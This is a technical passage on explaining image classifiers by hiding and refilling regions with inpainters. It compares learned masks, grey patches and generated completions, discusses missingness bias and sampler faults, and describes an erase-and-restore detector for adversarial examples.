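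The search hides pixels that the inpainter restores exactly. Each pixel of the completion is z times the original value plus (1 − z) times the fill, so for a given fill, changing z affects the score in proportion to the difference between the original and the fill. When the two are equal, z affects only the size penalty, and the search hides the pixel to reduce that penalty. The sufficient region therefore contains what the classifier needs and the inpainter cannot restore.

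### What the learned masks achieved on ImageNet

Chang and colleagues tested the search in 2018 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, mainly with the classifier ResNet. They compared six fills. The three simple ones were the average colour of the training images, a blurred copy of the photograph, and random colours. The other three used the visible part of the photograph: the average of nearby pixels, a variational autoencoder (VAE), and an inpainting network called the Contextual Attention GAN (CA-GAN).

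They measured the results in two ways, both starting from the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel with θ above 0.5. The localisation error is the share of photographs in which this rectangle fails to match a box that people drew around the object. A match requires the shared area to be more than half of the area that the two cover together. The saliency metric, which comes from Dabkowski and Gal, crops the photograph to the rectangle, enlarges the crop, and runs the classifier on it:

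saliency metric = ln( max(area, 0.05) ) − ln( probability of the class on the crop )

The area is a fraction of the whole image, and lower values are better. A rectangle covering a quarter of the image scores −0.69 if the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.5 on the crop, and +0.92 if it gives 0.1. For comparison, Chang and colleagues included simple boxes and a network that Dabkowski and Gal had trained to produce a region in a single pass. These are the averages over 50,000 photographs:

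| Source of the region | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.029 |
| Centred box covering half the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| Box drawn by people | 0% | 0.392 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's network | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| Learned mask, average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Learned mask, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Learned mask, random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Learned mask, nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
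| Learned mask, VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Learned mask, CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

CA-GAN has the best saliency metric in the table, but only the whole image has a worse localisation error. These results are compatible because a small region can suffice for the class without covering most of the animal. The other five fills all do worse on the saliency metric than a fixed, centred box. The metric uses a rectangle that encloses the whole region, so a single stray cell far from the object can enlarge it, and scattered masks score much worse. The metric involves no inpainter, so CA-GAN gets no advantage from having supplied the fills during the search. However, the rectangle also restores pixels that the search had hidden, so a good score does not prove that the region itself suffices.

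Another test refilled pixels in order of their θ on 1,533 correctly classified photographs and counted how many pixels had to be refilled to lower the log-odds by a given share. Masks learned with the VAE and CA-GAN required the fewest. CA-GAN also supplied the fills for this test, which may favour its own masks, but masks learned with the VAE or nearby pixels also beat those learned with the three simple fills.

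Both the random masks and the inpainter, CA-GAN, contributed to the result. An earlier method by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi optimises a single mask of blend weights, in which a pixel may be 60% original and 40% blur. On 1,000 photographs, it scored 1.097 on the saliency metric, where lower is better, and random masks with the same blur scored 0.763. CA-GAN fills gaps in an image, so using it with blend weights requires a cut-off to determine which pixels to remove. The best of eight cut-offs scored 0.535 and the worst 1.426. Random masks with CA-GAN scored −0.092.

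More recently, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, replaced the inpainter with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. They minimise the squared difference between the classifier's output on the composite and its output on the original, plus a size penalty. This penalises a composite that makes the classifier more confident than the original did, whereas Chang and colleagues' objective rewards it. When only the 10% of pixels their method ranked highest stayed visible and interpolation with noise filled the rest, a vision transformer (a newer type of image classifier) gave the class an average probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the best competing method. The comparison didn't include Chang and colleagues' method, so it doesn't show whether using an inpainter during the search would do better on current classifiers.

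### Masks that exploit the classifier's weaknesses

A search over masks, unlike an inpainter filling a fixed mask, adjusts thousands of numbers to push the classifier's output in a chosen direction, as an attacker does. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that a classifier confidently recognises as a tabby cat. Multiplying its pixels by a particular grid of blend weights changes the picture almost imperceptibly, but the classifier no longer recognises the cat. The altered picture is an adversarial example, and the grid gives no useful information about where the cat is.

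A search can do this even if every pixel must be either kept or replaced outright. The linear classifier from the previous section has 1,000 masked pixels, weights of +0.1 and −0.1, and a score of 1. Suppose a fill differs from the original by 0.03 at each pixel, upwards or downwards at random. Replacing all 1,000 pixels shifts the score by only about 0.1, since most of the changes cancel. A search that chooses pixel by pixel will replace only the 500 or so whose change lowers the score. Each lowers it by 0.003, so together they lower it by 1.5 and the class flips. The resulting mask is a scatter of dots unrelated to any object.

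The search can exploit individual pixels only if the fill stays the same throughout. If the generator draws a new fill at every step, a pixel that lowered the score in one step may well raise it in the next. Dabkowski and Gal redraw their fills for a similar reason, using blur half the time and a random colour with noise the other half. A coarse grid also helps, because it stops the search from choosing single pixels.

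Chang and colleagues looked for such artefacts in their own maps. On 1,971 photographs, they measured how much of each region lay outside a hand-drawn box around the object, and CA-GAN had the smallest share. The simple fills produced more artefacts, possibly because they create edges that mislead the network's early layers. Every fill produced artefacts when λ was low. Stronger smoothing removed more of them but could also remove real signal.

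The search for a destroying region was more prone to artefacts than the search for a sufficient one. Chang and colleagues suspect that changing the decision is too easy, because the completions can support any other class, whereas for a sufficient region they must support one particular class. They therefore used the sufficient version in the rest of their experiments.

### From a changed class to what the classifier relies on

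If refilling a region changes the predicted class, the output must depend on something in that region, because the two images are identical everywhere else. But the original content may not have been the evidence for the first class, since the fill may have added evidence for another. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a plain green patch, which may look like grass and raise the probability of animals that often appear with grass, such as giraffes. An inpainter can also add evidence, for instance by painting a swan's neck where a goose's neck was. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) do this deliberately in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, steering the completions of a chosen region towards another class.

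If refilling a region leaves the class unchanged, we can conclude even less about that region, because the same evidence may be present elsewhere in the image. Dabkowski and Gal show this with a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region contains parts of one seal's face, including whiskers, and is enough for the classifier to be more than 90% confident. The destroying region is much larger because it has to remove the evidence from all the seals. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which a small patch is enough for the classifier to identify the class, but removing that patch doesn't reduce its confidence.

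Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often a small part of a photograph is enough for VGG, an older network, to keep most of its confidence. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 49 patches and replaced the patches they hid with black or blur. A set of patches counted as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the confidence on the full image and no smaller part of the set did. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the image.

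When no two sufficient sets could share a patch, 79% to 87% of the photographs had only one set and 9% to 15% had two, depending on the search method. The paper reports about two sets per image, but its breakdown gives an average of at most about 1.2. These counts are lower limits because the searches were not exhaustive and the grid was coarse. Sets that share a patch are more common, and hiding that patch could disable several of them at once.

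Chang and colleagues' map cannot show such alternatives because each pixel has an independent probability, which leaves no way to represent "either seal, but not both". Four runs from different random starts gave similar maps, which shows that the search is stable but not that it has found every sufficient region.

A sufficient region is also specific to one classifier. In one bird photograph, Chang and colleagues found that an older network, AlexNet, depended more on the body, while VGG and ResNet depended more on the head. Trędowicz and colleagues measured how much such regions overlap, dividing the shared area by the combined area. When they repeated their search on the same network from different random starts, the average overlap was about 0.6. The overlap between regions for a vision transformer and a convolutional network was only 0.13. They also warn that a region is sufficient only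 with the fill used to find it.

### When the inpainter restores the object

An inpainter may restore a goose's masked head so well that the class never changes, even though the classifier depends on the head. The test can also make the reverse error and attribute the decision to something the classifier ignores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates this with a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first, on data where the two inputs are always equal.

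If the first value of the input (1, 1) is hidden, a generator that has learned the data uses the second value to restore it, so the consistency is 100%. By the definition above, the second input is then a smallest sufficient region, although the function never uses it. If the fill ignores the visible part and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the consistency drops to 50%, and only the first input meets the definition. Janzing and colleagues make this point with Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. The unused input gets a value of 1/4 with fills that depend on the visible part, and 0 with fills that ignore it.

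One of Chang and colleagues' photographs shows a tench, a freshwater fish, in a net, and their map highlights part of the net. They suggest that the net is relevant to the classifier's prediction. The classifier may instead respond only to fish, while the inpainter paints something fish-like whenever the image contains a net. Inspecting the completions helps to distinguish these explanations. If the classifier still returns "tench" when nothing like a fish has reappeared, it must be using the net. Repeating the search with a second inpainter is another check, but two inpainters trained on similar photographs may restore the same fish.

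Janzing and colleagues conclude that fills should ignore the visible part, contrary to the argument from Covert and colleagues in the first section. On this view, the classifier may actually use the saxophone pixels that Zintgraf and colleagues wanted to discount. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice of fill depends on the purpose. Fills that ignore the visible part suit questions about what the model computes, and fills conditioned on the visible part suit questions about what the features reveal in the data. For photographs, though, fills that ignore the visible part can produce nonsense images like the one mentioned in the first section.

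Refilling also reveals little about features whose absence affects the decision. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, ask how a classifier's decision about a woman's face would have changed if she had a beard. An inpainter that fills in the chin from the rest of the face will almost never paint one, so the class may stay the same in every completion even if a beard would have changed it. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also points out that hiding parts of a medical scan helps to locate a tumour that the classifier has reported, but is less informative when the classifier has found none.

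### Averages that hide a split

Both methods reduce the completions to an average. In the first section's goose example, all twenty completions got a probability of 0.55 for "goose". If ten completions with a dark head had instead got 0.99 and ten with a pale head 0.11, with the remaining probability on "swan", the average would be the same, and so would the weight of evidence. But the consistency would be 50% instead of 100%, and the split would show that the decision depends on the colour of the head.

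Chang and colleagues average log-odds instead of probabilities, which gives more influence to completions that the classifier is very confident about. If the classifier gives "goose" a probability of 0.9999 on eight of twenty completions and 0.1 on the other twelve, the log-odds are about 9.2 and −2.2. Their average is about 2.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.91. In the search, this would count as strong support for "goose", although the classifier assigns 60% of the completions to another class.

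The search fills each sampled mask once, so its score mixes the effect of different masks with the effect of different fills. A tester can separate the two by keeping the final region fixed, generating many new fills for it and counting how often the classifier predicts each class.

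## Grey patches compared with generated completions

Many explanation methods for images hide a region by painting it grey or blurring it. Chirag Agarwal and Anh Nguyen tested how much the results change when an inpainter fills the region instead. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, which they presented at a conference in 2020, they put an inpainter into three existing methods:

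- Sliding patch moves a grey square of 29 by 29 pixels across the image in steps of three pixels. At each of 66 by 66 positions, it records how far the probability of the class falls.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) divides the image into 50 irregular regions and greys out 1,000 random sets of them. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's probability from which regions are visible, and takes each region's weight as its importance.
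- Meaningful perturbation is the method by Fong and Vedaldi mentioned in the previous section. It searches for the smallest mask that lowers the probability of the class when the masked part is blurred.

For the first two methods, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the grey with the output of DeepFill, the GAN-based inpainter that Chang and colleagues had also used. At 0.2 seconds per fill, one sliding-patch map takes up to 15 minutes. For meaningful perturbation, adding an inpainter to the original search had not improved the maps in early trials, so they used a new search. It starts with nothing hidden and hides two more cells of a 28-by-28 grid at each step, choosing those to which the probability is most sensitive, until the probability falls to chance level. They ran the new search once with blur and once with the inpainter, so only the difference between these two runs shows the effect of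 the fill.

### One freight car with different fills

One of their photographs shows a freight car, which the classifier recognises with a probability of 0.832. The last column gives the weight of evidence, calculated with the formula from the previous section:

| Masked part | Fill | Probability of "freight car" | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a square on the car | grey | 0.391 | 2.9 bits |
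| a square on the car | inpainted | 0.840 | −0.1 bits |
| background around the car | grey | 0.003 | 10.7 bits |
| background around the car | inpainted | 0.898 | −0.8 bits |

The grey fills suggest that the classifier depends far more on the background than on the car. With the inpainter, neither region seems to matter. But the inpainter completed the car in the second row, so the probability of 0.840 doesn't show that the classifier ignores the masked part. When the inpainter removed the whole car, the probability fell to 0.001.

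Blurring the entire photograph also gave 0.001, but this was not typical. Across 2,000 fully blurred photographs, the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. In a separate test, Agarwal and Nguyen covered exactly the bird in each of 1,000 photographs. Another classifier still named 26.4% of the birds correctly after blurring, 13.3% after a grey fill (the figure mentioned in the first section) and 8.9% after inpainting. They say that blurred or grey birds remain three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, but that ratio holds only for blur. Random noise left 4.4% recognisable, so an unrealistic fill can remove more evidence than the inpainter does.

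### Localisation, deletion and sensitivity to settings

The main comparison used 2,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. Agarwal and Nguyen measured localisation error on ImageNet only, and used the saliency metric from the previous section on both collections. They also used a deletion score, which greys out pixels in order of their importance on the map and averages the classifier's probability along the way. Lower values are better in every column:

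| Method and fill | Localisation error | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 | Saliency, ImageNet | Saliency, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch, grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.256 | 0.377 | 1.131 |
| Sliding patch, inpainted | 38.95% | 0.177 | 0.194 | 0.312 | 1.115 |
| LIME, grey | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 0.960 |
| LIME, inpainted | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.957 |
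| Meaningful perturbation, original | 29.35% | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.118 | 1.041 |
| New search, blur | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.198 | 0.089 | 0.933 |
| New search, inpainted | 24.03% | 0.131 | 0.187 | 0.054 | 0.916 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 27.9% | 0.164 | 0.199 | 0.107 | 0.926 |

The inpainter improved every figure, but some of the gains are tiny. With it, sliding patch localised the object correctly in 59 more of the 2,000 photographs, LIME in 30 more and the new search in about seven more. Nearly all of the improvement over the original meaningful perturbation came from the new search. The paper says the new search has the best deletion scores, but in its published figures LIME with the inpainter does better on both collections. Sliding patch localises objects hardly better than taking the whole image as the object. The paper gives the error of that baseline as 39.7% in one place and 38.56%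 in another.

The inpainted maps scored better than the maps made with grey, even though the deletion score itself uses grey and might therefore favour the grey maps. This makes the result somewhat more convincing.

In Chang and colleagues' own experiments, their method had a localisation error of 57.0%, about twice the figure here. The two figures aren't comparable, because Agarwal and Nguyen chose the best cut-off for each method on 1,000 separate photographs and kept only correctly classified images. They attribute their method's advantage over Chang and colleagues' to the choice of region. In a search for a sufficient region, the inpainter has to paint a background around an object, and DeepFill tended to paste feathers and beaks into it. DeepFill does better when the object is hidden and it fills the gap with background. This explanation is plausible, but the two methods also search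 differently, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

The sensitivity test compared maps made with different patch sizes, random samples of masks or mask resolutions, using 1,000 photographs from each collection. Similarity between maps was measured on a structural index where 1 means identical. When generated completions replaced grey patches, the score for LIME with 150 regions rose from 0.16 to 0.37 on ImageNet and from 0.12 to 0.31 on Places365. The new search's score barely changed on ImageNet (0.476 to 0.479), though its pixel rankings became more stable. For sliding patch, similarity rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on ImageNet, but agreement between pixel rankings fell from 0.40 to 0.32. That agreement also fell on Places365.

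The appendix of the same paper describes photographs, mostly of birds and medium-sized objects, for which LIME produced more stable maps with grey patches than with inpainting. In some of these cases, the classifier still assigned a high probability to every inpainted version, so the linear model had little variation to fit. Stability is a weak test, since a method that returned the same map for every photograph would pass it.

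### Missingness bias

A grey patch removes evidence, but it can also push the classifier towards particular classes. Agarwal and Nguyen examined the classifier's predictions for 100,000 altered images that LIME made from 200 photographs. About 20.5% of the grey versions fell into three of the thousand classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom. With inpainted regions, the predictions were spread almost evenly across the classes. They also found that a 53 by 53 pixel grey square completely outside the box around the object changed the probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted square.

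Researchers call this missingness bias, meaning that the fill used to replace missing content acts as evidence for some class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) separates two sources of this bias, the colour of the fill and the shape of the mask. Black squares scattered over a picture look like a maze or a crossword. A prairie grouse with its body blacked out is often classified as a "black grouse". When sunglasses on a face are masked out, the shape of the mask still suggests sunglasses.

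The grey patch's colour and outline can distort consistency in opposite directions. If the colour suggests a different class, consistency is too low, because the decision changes although the hidden content may not have mattered. If the outline suggests the original class, the decision stays the same although the object is gone, which makes consistency too high.

Balasubramanian and Feizi demonstrated the problem by hiding 16-by-16-pixel squares in different orders and averaging a ResNet-50's accuracy as they hid more of the image. With grey squares, average accuracy was 0.37 when they hid the most important squares first and 0.24 when they hid squares at random. Random removal should have reduced accuracy less, but it reduced it more because scattered squares resemble a maze, while the important squares mostly lie together.

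Their remedy, layer masking, keeps the hidden region out of the computation. A convolutional network processes an image in layers, and each value in a layer depends on a small square of values in the layer before. The method treats every such layer as follows:

1. It blanks the masked values and fills a narrow strip just inside the edge of the mask with averages of neighbouring visible values, so that the layer does not respond to an artificial edge.
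2. It applies the layer.
3. It marks an output as visible if at least one visible value contributed to it, and passes this new mask to the next layer.

Layer masking counts only the visible positions when the network takes its final average over positions. With this method, average accuracy was 0.58 when squares were removed at random and, as expected, lower when the important squares were removed first, at 0.48. The network stayed above 70% accuracy with up to half of the image hidden in random squares.

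Training a network on images with grey rectangles is simpler, but it only partly solves the problem. Such a network handles grey well, but it still used the outline of the mask for classes such as sunglasses. Layer masking is limited as a way to count classes because it requires access to the network's layers and gives only one answer per mask. That answer is based on the visible part alone, so it doesn't show how the decision would vary with different content in the gap.

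Text classifiers have a similar problem with masked words. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) replaced words with the symbol for an unknown word, starting with the most important, until the class changed. They compared BERT with RoBERTa, a closely related model, on classifying Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. The two were about equally accurate, scoring 90.3 and 90.7 out of 100. But when every word was masked, BERT's classification stayed the same for only 9% of the comments, and RoBERTa's for 86%.

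Predictions can change erratically as more words are masked. In a film review example from Crothers and colleagues, "The beautiful images and solemn words", the predicted probability of a favourable review fell from 99% to 72% after three words were masked, then rose to 95% when only "words" was left. The models' internal representations of masked texts were also far from those of ordinary texts. Crothers and colleagues infer that each model responds to masked text in its own unpredictable way, although they did not test this against refilled text. RoBERTa's result may be the better one, because deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic.

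### Completions that fit the visible part, or fills that ignore it

Realistic fills avoid missingness bias, but they bring back the dispute from the previous section over whether a fill should depend on the visible part of the input. Janzing and colleagues' example had two inputs that were always equal. It is easier to see where the two sides disagree if the inputs are equal only most of the time.

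Let each of two features be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them agree in 90% of cases. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the consistencies are:

| Masked | Fills drawn given the visible part | Fills that ignore the visible part |
|---|---|---|
| first feature | 90% | 50% |
| second feature | 100% | 100% |
| both features | 50% | 50% |

The two kinds of fill disagree only when the first feature alone is hidden, because the conditional fill usually restores it from the second.

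With conditional fills, methods that combine several masks also give the unused second feature some of the credit. Revealing it on its own raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, an increase of 0.4, and revealing it after the first feature adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.2, and the first feature gets 0.3. With fills that ignore the visible part, the second feature gets 0 and the first gets 0.5.

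Janzing and colleagues consider the 0.2 an error because changing the second feature never changes the output. Christopher Frye and colleagues, who argued in 2020 for keeping explanations on the data manifold (the region of inputs that occur in practice), consider such credit useful. Suppose the first feature is an applicant's district and the second is ethnicity. If a model uses only the district, its decisions still match ethnicity in 90% of cases, and a score of zero for ethnicity would hide this. They also object that fills which ignore the visible part make an explanation depend on how the model treats kinds of input absent from its training data.

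The choice of fill depends on whether the link between the features will hold. If the two features are always equal, a model that returns the first, a model that returns the second and a model that requires both to be 1 give identical results on all real data. Conditional fills keep the features equal, so distinguishing these models requires fills that break the link. The difference between the models matters once the link breaks in use, for instance because someone deploys the model in another country or deliberately alters one feature.

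With photographs, fills that ignore the visible part often produce nonsense images. A tester then can't separate the classifier's reaction to the nonsense from its reaction to the missing content, and grey patches cause much the same problem. Completions conditioned on the visible part are therefore usually more practical, provided that the inpainter generates each kind of completion with the right frequency.

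### Faults of inpainters as samplers

An ideal inpainter would paint each possible content as often as it occurs behind that visible part in reality. Suppose an actual inpainter does this most of the time but goes wrong in a share a of its draws. If c is the true consistency and c′ is the consistency among the faulty draws, the test will report

measured consistency = (1 − a) · c + a · c′

If the true consistency is 95% and one draw in ten is faulty, the measured consistency lies between 85.5% (every faulty draw changes the class) and 95.5% (none does). If the true consistency is 10%, it lies between 9% and 19%. Faulty draws can therefore lower a high consistency much more than they can raise it, and the opposite holds for a low one.

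**Inserted objects.** Inpainters sometimes add objects that the scene gives no reason to expect. In *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted such cases across 2,000 test images. Human judges found 274 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older diffusion model, and 27 for FLUX.1 Fill, the newer inpainter that Vashurin and colleagues used. A vision-language model judge found 675 and 72, so the ranking of the two inpainters is more reliable than the counts.

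An unrelated object usually lowers consistency, because the classifier may name the new object instead. Other insertions raise it, such as when the inpainter paints the removed object back in. Wang, Yu and colleagues list shadows, similar objects nearby and the shape of the mask among the cues that lead an inpainter to do this. A correct sampler should use a shadow, because it belongs to the visible part. But if the tester drew the mask around the object, the outline gives the inpainter information that the visible part doesn't contain, so the sunglasses problem can occur with an inpainter too.

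Many current inpainters work on a compressed version of the image, and decoding it slightly changes brightness and hue, which leaves a faint edge along the mask. If the classifier responds to that edge, the edge can raise or lower consistency in the same ways as the outline of a grey patch.

**Blurred averages.** A network that learns to minimise squared error predicts the mean of all possible contents. If geese have either dark or pale heads, it paints something in between. Wang, Yu and colleagues use such a network, a masked autoencoder, to steer a diffusion model away from inserted objects. They describe the effect as reweighting the original distribution, with d for the distance between a fill and the autoencoder's prediction and λ for the strength of the steering:

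p_λ(m′ | v) ∝ p(m′ | v) · exp(−λ d²)

With FLUX, this cut the number of insertions that people found from 27 to 5. But some scenes do have a person or a boat behind the mask. Suppose 80% of the correct fills are plain background at a distance of zero, and 20% contain an object for which λd² = 2. Steering reduces the share of fills with objects from 20% to about 3%. If the class changes only when an object is present, consistency rises from 80% to 97%. This is useful for erasing a tourist from a holiday photograph, but a tester who counts classes will overestimate consistency.

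An inpainter that varies its fills too little pushes the measured consistency away from 50%, while too much variety has the opposite effect. The formula for linear classifiers with Gaussian completions shows this, because consistency there depends on the mean score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the inpainter varies its fills only half as much as it should, this ratio doubles, so a true consistency of 69% becomes 84% and a true 31% becomes 16%.

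**Approximate conditioning.** Most diffusion models learn the distribution of whole images, so the sampler has to make the result match the visible part. The simplest way is to overwrite that part with a suitably noisy copy of the original at every step. *RePaint* also repeatedly adds noise back and removes it again, so that the masked part can adjust to the visible part. *LanPaint* (Zheng, Lan and Wang, 2025) points out that the noisy copy is never adjusted to fit the masked part. A fill that starts badly can therefore get stuck where it is more likely than similar fills but still very unlikely overall. This happened more often when the sampler took fewer and larger steps, as fast samplers do.

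Zheng and colleagues let both parts adjust to each other while the noise is still present. They prove that the fills follow the model's exact conditional distribution once this process has converged and the noise has gone. In practice, they stop after five or ten rounds per step, and the model only approximates real images. They compared six methods on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where the correct answer is known, and theirs came closest to it. Stuck fills are unlikely content, so they will mostly lower consistency when it is high, but they raise it if they happen to favour the original class.

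On photographs, only a fill's resemblance to the original content could be measured, which does not show whether the inpainter produces different fills at the right frequencies. If 70% of geese in such scenes have dark heads, an inpainter that always paints a dark head matches the original 70% of the time. One that paints dark and pale heads at the correct rates matches it only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so it scores lower even though it is the better sampler.

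A kind of fill that should appear once in ten draws is missing from 59% of sets of five. This makes single results noisy but doesn't bias them, because the kind appears too often in other sets. A generator designed to make the pictures in a set differ from each other does bias the results. For example, if one goose in twenty has a pale head and only a pale head changes the class, the true consistency is 95%, but a set of four that always includes one pale head gives 75%.

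A tester can check for several of these faults without knowing the correct distribution. If the inpainter samples correctly, the original content is one more draw from the same distribution as the completions. Averaged over many photographs, a completion should then get the same class as the original as often as two completions get the same class as each other. In the example with 70% dark heads, if the class depends only on the colour of the head, a correct sampler gives 58% for both rates. The inpainter that always paints dark heads gives 70% and 100%, so the check detects its fault. Equal rates don't prove that the sampler is correct, since different faults can cancel out. The check also requires masks placed without regard to what they hide. If the mask is drawn around the goose, the original always contains a goose, while even a perfect inpainter should sometimes paint only water.

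## Adversarial inputs that change class when refilled

Refilling can also reveal that someone has tampered with an image. Zuo and Zeng (2021), in *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore*, erased random pixels from images, filled them in again and compared the classifier's outputs before and after. Clean images usually kept their class, but adversarial examples usually lost the wrong class that the attack had caused. Low consistency between the two outputs therefore suggests that an image has been attacked.

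The method targets attacks that keep the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, small. Zuo and Zeng tested it against two such attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a class the attacker chooses. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the image, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the class changes.

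Their detector works as follows:

1. Erase a random 10% of the pixels.
2. Fill them with an inpainting algorithm that Alexandru Telea published in 2004. It works inwards from the edge of each gap and computes every missing pixel from known pixels nearby.
3. Repeat this with new random masks until there are eleven restored images.
4. Run the classifier on the input and on all eleven restored images.
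5. Pass the twelve sets of class probabilities to a second classifier, trained on clean and adversarial images, which decides whether the input is adversarial.

The second classifier receives 120 numbers for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, Zuo and Zeng first compress each set of 1,000 probabilities to ten numbers.

Telea's algorithm always gives the same fill for the same mask, so the eleven restored images differ only because their masks do. The share that keeps the class is therefore an average over masks with one fill each, and doesn't measure how consistent the class is across different fills of one mask. This suits attack detection, because an attacker's pattern usually covers the whole image and the detector doesn't need to find out which region matters. The surrounding pixels also leave little room for the fills to vary. When 10% of the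 pixels are erased at random, 43% of the erased pixels still have all eight neighbours intact.

### What refilling did to clean and attacked images

Zuo and Zeng took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet classified correctly, made three adversarial versions of each, and erased between 5% and 15% of the pixels. The classifier recognised only 24.2% to 35.9% of the clean images before the erased pixels were refilled, but 90.5% to 96.6% afterwards. Erasing and refilling also reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to between 3.1% and 7.1%. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 5% of the pixels erased and refilled, 96.3% of the clean images kept their class, and about 4.1% of the attacks still worked.

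The attacks had succeeded on all of these clean images, so each had an adversarial example close by, but refilling gave almost no sign of this. The same was true of the linear classifier in an earlier section.

A single refill would be a poor detector, because it changes the class of several clean images in a hundred. Suppose each refill of a clean image changed the class with a probability of 6.5%, independently of the others. Then 52% of clean images would show at least one change in eleven refills, but only about 3 in 100,000 would show six or more. In practice, the changes probably concentrate in images that are hard to classify anyway, and extra masks help little with those. The measured error rates fit this, since the detectors wrongly flagged far more clean images than 3 in 100,000:

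| Images and attacked network | Clean images flagged | Carlini–Wagner examples detected | DeepFool examples detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.0–0.6% | 100% | 98.3–99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.9–2.8% | 99.2–99.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 2.7–3.5% | 97.9–99.3% | 93.7–95.0% |

The ranges cover two kinds of second classifier and, for Carlini–Wagner, three attack settings. The abstract's detection rate of over 98% for L2 attacks is too high for DeepFool on ImageNet.

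Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one ImageNet photograph in a thousand were adversarial, a detector that catches 99% of them and flags 2.7% of the clean ones would raise about 27 false alarms for every attack it caught.

The quality of the fill greatly affected detection. When Zuo and Zeng replaced Telea's algorithm with a simple median filter on CIFAR-10, the probability that the detector ranked a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one fell from 99.5% to 91.6% with one kind of second classifier, and from 99.9% to 93.7% with the other.

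They also tried a single score without a second classifier. If f is the set of class probabilities on the input and g the set on a restored image, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ f_c · ln( f_c / g_c ), summed over all classes c

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If "goose" falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and "swan" is the only other class, the divergence is about 0.02. If an attacked image goes from 0.55 for "swan" to 0.95 for "goose", it is about 0.98. A shift from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the class but gives a divergence below 0.001, so near-ties barely affect this score, although they count in full towards consistency.

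On 1,000 pairs of clean and adversarial ImageNet photographs, with the divergence averaged over ten refills, the best threshold flagged 96.1% of the Carlini–Wagner examples and none of the clean images. For DeepFool, it flagged 89.3% of the adversarial examples and 0.5% of the clean images. The detection rates would probably be slightly lower with a threshold chosen on other images.

### Why restoring a tenth of the pixels is enough

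Zuo and Zeng attribute the result to the altered pixels working together, so that damaging some of them breaks the attack. Little damage is needed with the same linear classifier, which has 1,000 weights of +0.1 and −0.1 and starts with a score of 1. An attack that changes each pixel by 0.0101 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 1.01, to −0.01, just past the boundary. Restoring 100 of the pixels to their original values removes a tenth of that effect, which raises the score to about 0.09 and brings back the original class.

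Real fills are inexact, but if each filled pixel is off by about 0.03 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and shift the score by about 0.03. The clean image's score stays near 1, and the attacked image returns to its original class in more than 99% of refills. The visible neighbours of an erased pixel still carry the attacker's pattern, but in this example the pattern's sign alternates from pixel to pixel, so averaging the neighbours removes most of it.

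The refill thus removes only a small part of the pattern, which is enough because the attack stopped just after crossing the boundary. In the example, an attack only about 11% larger would still work after losing a tenth of its pixels. The detection rates therefore apply to attacks that stop early. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting that controls how far into the wrong class it goes, measured as the wrong class's lead in logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. Zuo and Zeng tested leads of 0, 0.4 and 1.0, and detection rates did not drop across this range. However, even a lead of 1.0 makes the wrong class only about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up, and other researchers have used the same attack with a lead of 40.

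The explanation also requires that a fill's errors rarely point in a harmful direction. Liu and Wei (2025) tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. For each image, they computed an adversarial change and 100 random changes of the same size, then gradually blended each random change into the adversarial one. For a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the blending range. Most images were safe in almost all random directions. A small group lay so close to a boundary that random changes could flip their predicted class, and such images would cause false alarms in a detector based on refilling.

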